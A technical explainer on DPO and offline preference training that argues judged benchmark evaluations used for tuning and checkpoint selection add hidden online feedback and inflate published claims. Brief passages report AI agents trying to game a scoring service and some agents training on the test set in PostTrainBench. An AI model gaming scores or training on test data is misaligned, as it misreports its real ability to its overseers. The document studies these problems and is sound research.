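# Hidden online feedback in offline preference training: how tuning and benchmark selection affect claims about offline methods

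## Preference training with and without fresh samples

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, after the model has learned to write fluent text. People, or models standing in for them, compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more probable. Online methods sample new answers from the model while it trains and have them scored. Offline methods use a fixed collection of comparisons and draw no samples from the model during training, which makes them cheaper and simpler to run. The best known offline method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which a group at Stanford University published in 2023.

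Offline methods still require someone to choose a learning rate, a regularization strength, a stopping point and often the loss function. The usual way to choose is to train several models, sample answers from each, have a judge score the answers, and keep the model that does best. Those scores are feedback on the models' own output, which offline training is supposed to do without. How much this hidden feedback can help, and whether it distorts published claims about offline methods, depends on how the training works.

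### From imitation to preferences

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and it answers by sampling from that distribution. Pretraining on a very large body of text shapes the distribution first. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. The model learns by imitating these demonstrations, which someone has to supply. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons between answers are usually cheaper to collect than demonstrations.

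A comparison, or preference pair, consists of one prompt, two responses, and a record of which response the annotator preferred. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new date, while the rejected one suggests telling the professor that the student was busy.

One way to use such pairs is to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a single number, r. The link between numbers and preferences is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. For two responses a and b to the same prompt,

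P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred over the other. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model, π, to produce responses with high reward, while a penalty holds it near a reference model, π_ref. The reference is normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT. The objective is to maximize

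(average reward of responses sampled from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), summed over all responses y.

The divergence is the average, over responses the trained model would produce, of the log of the ratio between each response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two models are identical. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two answers and the trained model splits it 80 to 20, the divergence is 0.19; at 99 to 1 it is 0.64. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model among responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few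 high-reward answers.

This objective averages the reward over responses sampled from π itself. Standard RLHF, which typically uses the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm, is therefore an online method that has to generate text throughout training.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to pursue the same objective without the separate reward model and without the sampling. Their derivation starts from a known fact: for any reward r, the RLHF objective has an exact solution,

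π_best(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z.

The best model takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by Z so that everything sums to one. Z is a sum over all possible responses to the prompt, far too many to compute. But the equation also runs backwards, giving the reward in terms of the model:

r(y) = β · log( π_best(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z.

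Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is a formula for the probability of a preference that contains only the two language models. Put the model under training, π, in the place of π_best, ask for the recorded preferences to be as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss. For a chosen response a and a rejected response b,

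loss = −log σ(β · m), where m = log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ) − log( π(b) / π_ref(b) ).

The margin m measures how much the trained model has shifted toward a and away from b, relative to the reference. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of this loss over the dataset.

The regularization strength β controls how strongly the loss discourages moving away from the reference model. If annotators prefer a to b three times out of four, the loss is lowest where σ(β · m) = 0.75, or where β · m is about 1.1. With β = 1, the trained model's odds of a over b are then three times the reference model's odds. With β = 0.1, they are about 59,000 times as high. Most datasets have only one judgment per pair, in which case the loss has no minimum. It keeps falling as m grows, so the learning rate and the number of steps also affect how far the model moves. The gradient does weaken as the margin grows,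 which Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, trace to a factor σ(−β · m) that shrinks at a rate that depends on β. Rafailov and colleagues varied β a hundredfold in one experiment, from 0.05 to 5.

A toy case with three possible responses illustrates the mechanism. A is the chosen response, B is the rejected one, and C appears in no pair. β is 0.1, and the model is just a table of three scores that are converted to probabilities.

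| Model | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (in no pair) | Margin m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0 | 0.693 |
| After one DPO step | 32.6% | 18.0% | 49.4% | 1.00 | 0.644 |
| A different model | 10% | 3% | 87% | 1.61 | 0.616 |

Training begins at the reference, with a margin of zero. The gradient raises A's score and lowers B's by 0.5 each, which requires an unrealistically large learning rate of 10. Probability moves from B to A, and C barely changes.

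In the last row, the loss is lower still even though the chosen answer has lost half its probability, because the loss depends only on the ratio between A and B. This can happen in a real network because all its responses share the same weights. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the probability of the dataset's winning responses declined during training, most clearly in the offline runs. Zeng and colleagues discuss an extreme version in which the reference model gives a third answer zero probability. Some models that minimize the DPO loss still put most of their probability on that answer, although the data contain no information about it. The KL penalty in RLHF rules out such models. A low loss on the fixed pairs therefore doesn't determine what the model will write when sampled.

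### Where the responses come from

The DPO formula does not specify where the responses a and b come from. Tang and colleagues therefore used the same loss to compare offline and online training. They chose IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared error in place of the logistic function. Both versions drew prompts from the same fixed set, but the offline version took its responses from a dataset, while the online version sampled them from the current model. They also saved every pair that an online run generated and trained an offline run on those pairs in the same order, from the same starting weights. The offline run went through the same updates as the online run, apart from small numerical differences due to hardware.

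*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) defines offline methods as those that use only the responses in the preference dataset and draw no fresh samples from the learned model during training. These methods include DPO, IPO and a growing list of variants that change the shape of the loss, drop the reference model or add a further penalty.

Preference training can use a dataset that never changes, one that changes at every step, or something in between. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) describes this range with a single number, s, the number of weight updates between refreshes of the model that generates responses. Fully online training has s = 1, and offline training has s = ∞.

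| Version of DPO | Who writes the responses | When new responses arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, borrowed pairs | Other models or people | Never |
| Offline, self-generated pairs | The starting model, once | Never |
| Iterated | The model from the previous round | After each full pass through the data |
| Semi-online | A recent copy of the model | Every s updates, for example 5, 10 or 100 |
| Fully online | The current model | At every update |

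Both offline rows are common, and they differ in whether the starting model wrote the responses. In the original DPO recipe it does, but Rafailov and colleagues expected most users to take existing public datasets, and they did so themselves. Their dialogue experiment used 170,000 conversations whose final responses came from a language model they could not identify. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent on its own attempts. The SFT model makes several attempts at each task, and each of the two best is paired with each of the two worst, which gives four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. These pairs are on-policy data when training begins, meaning that the responses come from the model being trained or a close version of it. As the weights change, the pairs reflect an older version of the model.

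Iterated DPO corrects this periodically. It trains the model on the whole dataset, samples new responses from the trained model, labels them, and trains again. The fully online version collects new responses at every training step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the process. For each prompt, the current model generates several responses and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. The DPO loss then updates the weights, and the next step uses new responses from the updated model.

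All of these procedures use a judge, which may be a person, a reward model or a language model, but its role changes along the scale. In offline DPO on self-generated pairs, the reward model labels the data once, before training. In online DPO, it becomes what *CroCo* (2026) calls a live optimization target. Online training usually scores higher in published comparisons, though *CroCo* reports a case where offline training scored higher.

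### Win rates

Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so developers evaluate these models by comparison too. For each test prompt, they sample a response from the trained model, and a judge compares it with a response from a fixed baseline. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the trained model's response.

Rafailov and colleagues evaluated DPO this way on summaries of Reddit posts, with human-written summaries as the baseline and GPT-4 as the judge. DPO beat the baseline in about 61% of comparisons and PPO in 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (which controls how random the sampling is). On DPO's summaries, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 67% of the time under the instructions the researchers adopted, and the raters agreed with one another 65% of the time.

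Two public benchmarks later standardized the procedure. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, typical of what users asked an early chatbot called Alpaca. GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline responses, and a judge built on the same model estimates the probability that each new response is better than the baseline. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model identical to the baseline scores 50%. Because the judge tends to favor long answers, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a corrected version. It fits a regression that separates the effect of length from that of the model, then estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. Papers usually report this length-controlled win rate beside the raw one.

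Arena-Hard has 500 prompts and is meant to test harder requests. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started from 200,000 prompts that users typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models. A language model graded the prompts for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and the final set has two prompts from each of 250 topics. A judge, usually GPT-4 Turbo, compares the tested model's answer to each prompt with a baseline answer from GPT-4-0314, an early GPT-4 release. It rates each pair of answers on a five-point scale, once in each order, which makes 1,000 judgments per model.

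Both benchmarks are still used to test new offline methods. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes both among its tests, and Qu and colleagues compare their method with ten other preference losses on AlpacaEval 2. With a Llama model, their method reaches a length-controlled win rate of 22.7%, compared with 19.2% for plain DPO.

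These benchmarks are also cheap to run. In 2024 Li and colleagues put the cost at about $20 per model for Arena-Hard and $10 for AlpacaEval, so a team can afford to test every model it trains before the one it publishes. This use is legitimate. AlpacaEval began as a development metric for Alpaca, and Li and colleagues mention checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during a single training run) among the models that a good benchmark should be able to distinguish.

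Judged samples can therefore affect the final model even if it was never trained on them. In their instruction-following experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues selected checkpoints by sampling responses to about 470 held-out prompts and scoring them with the reward model that had labeled the training pairs. Their comparison included an offline DPO run. The weight updates in that run used no fresh samples, but the choice of checkpoint did, so it is unclear in what sense the procedure was offline.

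## Where evaluation feedback enters an offline training run

Checkpoint selection is one case of a larger cycle that surrounds many offline training runs. In pseudocode, this selection loop looks like this:

```
history = empty list
repeat until the evaluation budget runs out:
    c = choose a configuration (with or without reading history)
    model = copy of the reference model
    for each batch of pairs in the fixed dataset:
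        update model with the offline loss      # no sampling here
    for each evaluation prompt:
        response = sample from model
        score = judge(prompt, response)
    add (c, model, average score) to history    # <-- FEEDBACK RETURNS HERE
publish the model in history with the highest average score
```

The weight updates use only the fixed preference pairs. Information about the model's own outputs enters the run at the marked line and is never used to compute a gradient. It still affects the published model because the last line picks the highest score, and sometimes also because the team reads the history before choosing the next configuration.

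In a grid search, the team lists its configurations in advance, trains all of them, and uses the evaluation scores only once, to pick the best. If the team instead looks at the scores so far before choosing what to try next, it is reusing the feedback adaptively, and each new configuration can depend on every response judged before it.

*TrainExplorer* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents that fine-tune small language models, writes the loop as an optimization problem. The agents look for the training recipe s that maximizes E(θ_s), where θ_s is the model the recipe produces and E(θ_s) is its score under a fixed evaluator. Because the budget limits the number of attempts, the agents return the highest-scoring model they evaluated. The formula is the same whether the recipe uses online or offline training.

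A procedure contains hidden feedback if someone samples responses from a trained model, a judge scores them, and the scores affect which model the team reports. The judge can be a program that runs generated code or checks a final answer.

### What the scores can decide

The smallest decision that evaluation feedback can inform is when to stop training. A team can use judged samples to pick among the checkpoints of a finished run or to end a run early. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that checkpoints from the first 20–30% of training help to predict how configurations will rank at the end. Judging those checkpoints lets a team abandon weak runs, which saves computing time but uses judged responses.

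A team can also train one configuration several times with different random seeds and keep the best result. Even nominally identical runs differ. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) lists two models from what should be the same DPO recipe, the paper's own and the official release. GPT-4 scored them 7.888 and 7.810 on a benchmark with a ten-point scale.

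Teams most often tune the learning rate and β, and the best values depend on the benchmark. Mahadik and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same preference pairs at different learning rates. They found that a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ worked best on chat benchmarks scored by a language-model judge, while a rate five times as high worked best on benchmarks with fixed answers.

Even the dataset can depend on the scores. In the training runs that *AutoTrainess* (2026) analyzes, AI agents examine the remaining errors of their best model and add training examples that target those errors. The new dataset stays fixed while the next model trains, but its contents depend on an earlier model's outputs.

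Besides the dataset, evaluation feedback can enter through the loss function and the choice of what to publish. A team decides whether to write a paper and which models, benchmarks and comparisons to include, and readers rarely learn about the options it rejected.

### A search over loss functions

Lu and colleagues automated the choice of loss. They showed GPT-4 the code for several known losses, including DPO and IPO, along with the score of a model trained with each, and asked it to write a new loss. They checked that the new code ran, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model. Every run used the same starting model, preference pairs, learning rate and β (0.05), and took about half an hour on eight GPUs.

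The trained model then answered MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and GPT-4 graded the answers. The average grade went back into the conversation as the "fitness" of the proposed loss, along with a request for the next proposal. The researchers evaluated about 100 losses this way, with every weight update done offline. GPT-4 graded roughly 16,000 answers in total, although the proposing model received only one number per loss.

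The returned scores mattered. In a side experiment on image classification, the researchers withheld them, and GPT-4's proposals were worse and improved less often.

The best new loss scored 7.978 on MT-Bench, against 7.888 for DPO. This lead of 0.090 is barely larger than the 0.078 difference between the two DPO models. The new loss did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, with a length-controlled win rate of 11.4% against 12.8%, and on most measures in a summarization test.

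Lu and colleagues tried seven of the new losses on these further tasks and then singled out another one, which they named DiscoPOP. It had come sixth of the seven on MT-Bench, with 7.916. With m for the DPO margin, the loss is

loss = (1 − w) · log(1 + e^(−β·m)) + w · e^(−β·m), where w = σ(β·m / 0.05).

The first term is the DPO loss and the second is an exponential loss whose weight increases with the margin. DiscoPOP reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, two points above the researchers' own DPO model but about the same as the official DPO model's 14.7%. The researchers used these results in deciding which loss to call DiscoPOP, so AlpacaEval had become part of the selection loop.

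The search conditions also seem to have shaped DiscoPOP. In a later experiment, training had difficulty converging when β was 0.01 or lower, or 2.5 or higher. Lu and colleagues think this is probably because the search used only β = 0.05. On held-out preference pairs, DiscoPOP had the lowest accuracy of the four losses they plotted, so a search using only the fixed data would have ranked it last among them.

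### Loops run by AI agents

In several projects from 2026, AI agents run the whole loop, from preparing data to reading the scores. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent ten hours on one GPU to improve a base model on a single benchmark. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave a team of four Claude Opus 5.5 agents 104 hours and 32 GPUs to train one 4-billion-parameter model. The agents ran 500 jobs and requested 255 full evaluations, which scored 174 checkpoints. Each evaluation returned the scores and every graded answer, so the agents could study how a model failed.

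Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes a run where Claude agents made more than 150 attempts to reduce deception in a small model. In another experiment, the agents tried over 50 solutions in 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In an earlier project, Anthropic did not limit how often agents could submit work to the scoring service. It found that a cap suppressed attempts to game the score only when very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

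Agents also tend to continue training from the best checkpoint so far. In the runs that *AutoTrainess* covers, they did this 322 times and restarted from the base model 133 times. When they do continue, earlier scores determine the next run's starting weights as well as its settings.

Small evaluations can mislead such a loop. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) includes an agent's notes on 15 fine-tuning experiments. A test on 50 prompts gave a score of 0.52, above the untrained model's 0.473, but the standard error of 0.07 was larger than the difference. When the agent switched to all 541 prompts, the lead disappeared, and the agent concluded that its training recipe was making the model worse.

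Most of these projects rely on supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and programs do much of the grading. They show how large a selection loop can become, but they don't measure what it adds to an offline preference method.

### Counting the runs behind Apertus 1.5

Published reports usually give the final recipe and leave out the search that led to it, as Zhou and colleagues point out. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), which covers a pair of open models, is an exception because it describes its DPO sweeps on 8-billion-parameter models.

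| Sweep | Starting model | Settings varied | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, standard loss | Apertus 1.0 | 4 learning rates × 5 values of β × 3 batch sizes | 60 |
| Offline, length-normalized loss | Apertus 1.0 | 4 learning rates × 4 values of β | 16 |
| Offline, length-normalized loss, larger β | Apertus 1.0 | 3 learning rates × 2 values of β | 6 |
| Online | Intermediate Apertus 1.5 | 3 learning rates | 3 |
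| Offline, then online | Intermediate Apertus 1.5 | 3 learning rates in the online phase | 3 |

The three offline sweeps total 82 runs. The length-normalized loss divides each response's log-probability by its length, so it needs a much larger β. It beat the standard loss, and its best configuration (β = 25, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and 128 pairs per batch) became the offline recipe.

The team scored every run on 16 benchmarks and ranked the runs by average score. Only AlpacaEval used a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, as the judge. If each model answered all 805 AlpacaEval instructions, the judge evaluated about 66,000 responses across the offline sweeps. Programs graded the models' written answers to coding and mathematics problems. For some multiple-choice tests, the evaluation only compared the probabilities the model gave to fixed options, without sampling.

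AlpacaEval made up one sixteenth of the average, but it could still determine the ranking. The ten best runs with the standard loss had averages within 0.5 points of one another, while their AlpacaEval scores ranged from 31.4 to 44.4. That 13-point difference moves the average by 0.8 points.

Other parts of the pipeline used far more judged responses. To build the offline dataset, the team collected answers from 24 other models and had a judge rate 6.2 million of them. In the final online run of the smaller model, the judge scored 12 responses to each of 242,688 prompts, or about 2.9 million responses, 44 times as many as in all the offline sweeps combined.

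The six tuning runs with an online phase sampled from the model as it was at the start of that phase, not from the current model, because of an implementation error that the team later fixed. They were in effect offline runs on self-generated pairs, and the team then used the winning learning rate for true online training.

### Borderline cases

Leaked test data is a separate problem from choosing models by their benchmark scores. Some agents in *PostTrainBench* trained directly on the test set. Filtering the training data prevents this, but it doesn't stop benchmark scores from guiding model selection. After Zhou and colleagues removed benchmark questions from the public datasets that their agents used, the agents still chose models by their benchmark scores.

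Sampling pairs from the model itself does not create a selection loop either, because a single run on those pairs involves no selection. In a recipe like OffSeeker's, the information about the model's outputs is in the dataset before preference training begins, and anyone can count it. By contrast, none of the 24 models that wrote the offline pairs for Apertus 1.5 was an Apertus model, so during offline training on these pairs, only evaluation can supply information about what Apertus itself writes.

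A harder case is a team that copies its settings from an earlier paper and trains one model. The team has run no loop itself, but its model benefits from the judged samples used to choose those settings. The benefit may be small if the two situations differ. Mahadik and colleagues found that good DPO settings do not transfer reliably between model sizes or preference datasets. The Apertus team reused the settings from the previous generation's 8-billion-parameter model without a new search, including for the 70-billion-parameter model. It tested only one alternative, a learning rate five times as high, on an intermediate 8-billion-parameter model, and the averages changed by at most 0.1 points. A full count of the evaluation budget for the larger model would include the 82 runs on the smaller one.

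A team might also select with a reward model that it trained on the same fixed pairs. This adds no new preferences, which is a reason to call it offline, but it should count as feedback because the reward model scores responses that the trained model has just written. These may be unlike anything in the dataset. Standard RLHF is online because it also scores fresh responses.

Selecting a configuration by its loss on held-out pairs uses no online feedback, because it requires only the probabilities that the model gives to existing responses, not new samples from the model. A team that tunes this way can fairly call its whole procedure offline, but it may end up with a much worse model. The configurations that Mahadik and colleagues selected by held-out loss averaged 0.62 on chat benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is the best configuration and 1 is the worst.

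In the simplest case, a team trains one model, evaluates it once, and reports the score whatever it is. The evaluation budget is one, and there is no selection as long as the team commits to reporting the result. If ten teams each train one model and only the team with the highest score publishes, the published score has been selected from ten, even though each team evaluated only one model.

### Three kinds of inflation

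A misattributed gain is a real improvement that authors credit to the offline method, although it came from judged outputs in the selection loop. Across a grid of 16 DPO configurations for a 4-billion-parameter model, Mahadik and colleagues measured a gap of about 295 Elo points between the best and the worst, which means the best would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points, but the worst configurations fell below the SFT model, so the 176-point gain holds only for DPO with well-chosen settings.

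The misattributed gain is the difference between the selected model and the one the team would have picked without judged samples. It is smaller than 295 points, because no team would knowingly choose the worst configuration.

An overstated score includes luck that disappears on a new test. Zhou and colleagues' agents noticed this in their own records and evaluated 23 of their best candidates again. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. Across all 23, the first score was higher by 0.4 points on average, and by at most 1.1, on a 100-point scale. These differences probably understate the luck, because the repeated evaluations used the same questions and so could reveal a lucky set of samples but not a lucky match between a model and those questions.

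Unequal tuning distorts comparisons between methods. Anthropic compared its Claude agents with human safety researchers at reducing deception. On average, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, after more than 150 attempts in one run, while the methods of six experienced researchers closed 20%. The researchers had up to eight hours but could not revise their proposals in response to test results, and Anthropic cautions against treating this as a direct comparison. Some of the difference must come from the number of attempts, though the experiment doesn't show how much. The same problem arises when a paper compares a new loss tuned with a full grid search against DPO at default settings.

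### Is this just model selection?

One could object that this is ordinary model selection. Every machine-learning method has settings, and every team chooses them by testing several models. Teams using online methods do this too, as the Apertus sweeps show. If everyone selects, one could argue, the effect cancels out and offline methods are not a special case.

Choosing the best of several models is legitimate, and the chosen model may well be better. A comparison between two methods is fair if both receive the same evaluation budget and a final test on new prompts. A team with a judge that costs little to run may have no reason to care whether its procedure counts as offline.

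But selection cancels out only if the budgets are equal, and papers often do not report them. This problem has already appeared in offline reinforcement learning, which trains agents such as simulated robots on recorded data. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out that many papers in that field report methods tuned with undocumented online evaluations. Because the amount of tuning varies, the results are often not comparable. They propose defining a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each setting, so that researchers cannot adjust the range for every new task.

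Another problem with the objection is that ordinary supervised learning uses the same kind of information for training and selection. An image classifier's validation set contains the same kind of labeled examples as its training set. The equivalent for DPO would be held-out preference pairs, whereas judging fresh samples adds a different kind of feedback. This difference matters most to people who chose an offline method because judging is expensive, as when it requires medical or legal experts. They may be able to afford only one or two rounds of evaluation, so they can infer little about their own results from a score that took 82 runs to find.

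## Why the fixed dataset cannot choose the settings

A team that wants to stay fully offline, perhaps because its judges are expensive experts, could choose its settings by each trained model's loss or accuracy on held-out preference pairs. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) selects checkpoints this way. It holds out a quarter of each data source for validation and picks the checkpoint that most often raises the likelihood of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one.

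The plan works only if models that do well on held-out pairs also write responses that judges prefer. On average, the configurations that Mahadik and colleagues picked by held-out loss were closer to the worst than to the best. Earlier experiments help explain why.

### Good classifiers, poor writers

The mismatch could simply reflect a difference between judges. If people label the training pairs and GPT-4 judges the results, a model might learn the people's preferences perfectly and still score badly with GPT-4. Tang and colleagues ruled this out by using the same model to label the training pairs and judge the results, a design adapted from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on human comparisons, treated its preferences as the truth, and used it to relabel every training pair.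 The offline runs learned from these new labels. The online runs needed a judge during training, so the researchers trained a smaller proxy model on the same relabeled pairs. Finally, the golden model compared each trained model's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong baseline.

A model trained with DPO or IPO can also classify pairs, because a positive margin m predicts that the first response is preferred. In the offline runs, accuracy on the preference dataset rose from chance to between 60% and 70%. The online models stayed just below 50% but wrote better responses. Among the offline models alone, accuracy showed little correlation with win rate. This finding comes from plots of checkpoints from one run per task at default settings, so it is more relevant to deciding when to stop training than to choosing β.

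Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether classification accuracy and loss predict win rate across configurations. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three offline losses: DPO, IPO and a hinge loss called SLiC. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones to determine win rates. For DPO and SLiC, neither classification accuracy nor the value of the loss had a clear relationship with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relationship that came entirely from model size. Larger models had higher accuracy and higher win rates, but among models of one size, accuracy did not predict win rate.

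Preference pairs can fail to distinguish between very different models. In the toy case with responses A, B and C, again with β at 0.1, two such models can have exactly the same loss.

| Model | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (in no pair) | Margin m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0 | 0.693 |
| Trained model 1 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 1.79 | 0.608 |
| Trained model 2 | 4% | 1% | 95% | 1.79 | 0.608 |

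Both trained models make A four times as probable as B, so any margin computed from this pair is the same for both. But model 1 writes C half the time, while model 2 writes it almost always. Model 2 is therefore better if C is an excellent answer and far worse if C is nonsense. More held-out pairs would help only if they included C, and a real prompt has far too many possible responses for a dataset to include them all.

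Training can reach such solutions. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data and made the recorded sequences less probable.

Tang and colleagues also found that none of their models, online or offline, could classify its own samples significantly better than chance. An accuracy of 70% on recorded responses is therefore weak evidence about the responses the model writes itself.

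The DPO loss would be an unreliable criterion for choosing settings even if it were computed on fresh responses. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs two models and computes their losses on responses sampled fully online. The model with the lower loss (0.51 against 0.78) has the lower win rate over the original model (54% against 67%).

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the order in which models write. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an early mistake can harm everything that follows. The DPO margin gives every token equal weight, so a few decisive early tokens have little effect on it when the response is long. Xiao and colleagues therefore cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. For a Mistral model,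 this raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.9% to 24.7%. For an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, that win rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the Arena-Hard win rate fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. Early tokens seem to be only part of the explanation, and Xiao and colleagues call them one contributor.

### When to stop training

Even deciding when to stop a training run is hard using only the fixed dataset, because the warning signs in the data can appear too early or too late.

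Signs of overfitting can appear while further training still helps, as they did with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from 2023. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained the model with DPO on comparisons based on GPT-4's ratings. After one epoch (one full pass through the data), it classified its training pairs perfectly, which they took as a sign of strong overfitting. They went on anyway, varied the number of SFT and DPO epochs, and scored the resulting models on MT-Bench. The best model had one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. It scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and won 90.6% of comparisons on an early version of AlpacaEval, compared with 7.00 and 86.1% for a model with one epoch of each. With more than one epoch of SFT, however, longer DPO training made the model worse.

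Some of this improvement may be noise. Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, a newsletter article written soon after Zephyr's release, says that researchers often consider MT-Bench differences of this size to be within the margin of error, and that research labs commonly go with the highest score and move on quickly. The same writer worked on Tülu 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with Zephyr's settings. Tülu 2's AlpacaEval win rate rose by 5 points in the first epoch, 4 in the second and only marginally in the third. These gains support a second epoch more strongly than a third. Zephyr's sign of overfitting was accuracy on the training pairs, so its results do not show how a held-out measure would have performed.

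Held-out loss can keep improving after a model's win rate starts to fall. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) followed a 2.8-billion-parameter model through DPO training. They measured its win rate on 500 responses and its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Unlike the margin, ranking accuracy does not compare the model with the reference model. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and test loss kept falling. A team that waited for the lowest test loss would have trained past the peak in win rate. Ranking accuracy would not have identified the peak either, because it rose both before and after it.

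Chen and colleagues also found that ranking accuracy is low in finished models. A range of well-known chat models, including Llama 2 Chat and a version of Zephyr, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. One reason is that DPO can reduce its loss without correcting a wrong ranking. Let c be the log of the rejected response's probability divided by the chosen response's probability, both under the reference model. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only once

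loss ≤ −log σ(β · c).

Every pair starts with a DPO loss of 0.693. If the reference model makes the rejected response a thousand times as probable as the chosen one and β is 0.1, the loss on that pair has to fall below about 0.41 before the trained model ranks the chosen response higher. If the ratio is a billion, which is plausible for long responses, the loss has to fall below about 0.12. In one reported run, the model with the lowest validation loss had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

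In the summarization experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, win rate plotted against distance from the reference model forms a hump. It first improves as the model moves away, then declines. Runs with weak regularization peaked after about a quarter of the data, less than one epoch, and deteriorated from there. A formula that Gao and colleagues had developed for RLHF fits these curves well:

win rate ≈ d · (u − v · log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref).

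The curve peaks where log d = u/v − 1. A team can estimate the KL divergence by sampling from the model, without a judge. But u and v are constants fitted to judged win rates, and the team cannot use the formula to find the peak without them. The peak also varies between models. The 1-billion-parameter models began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter models trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated four intermediate checkpoints and the final model for each of 63 combinations of loss, β and model size, for a total of 315 judged models.

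Because the hump recurs across losses and model sizes, stopping near the top probably has a real benefit. But that benefit also depends on the judge, so it would be wrong to credit the offline loss alone.

Recent papers do select checkpoints and settings by their measured performance. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) includes a baseline called offline RLHF, which saves a checkpoint every 160 updates and keeps the one with the highest win rate on the test set. (Its preference data are fixed in advance, but it samples new responses while updating the model, so it is not strictly an offline method.) *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) tries several values of β and compares its new loss with DPO at values that scored well. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model the two nearly tie, with the new loss at 63.4% using β = 0.5 and DPO at 64.5%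 using β = 0.01. A team that used one method's β for both could have reached a different conclusion.

### Choices that need no judge

The fixed data can still rule out some configurations. A team can discard a run whose loss diverges or never falls, as can happen with DiscoPOP at extreme values of β. While the trained model stays close to the reference model, rising ranking accuracy is a reasonable sign that training is working. Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the reference term in the DPO loss and found that ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when the term was stronger.

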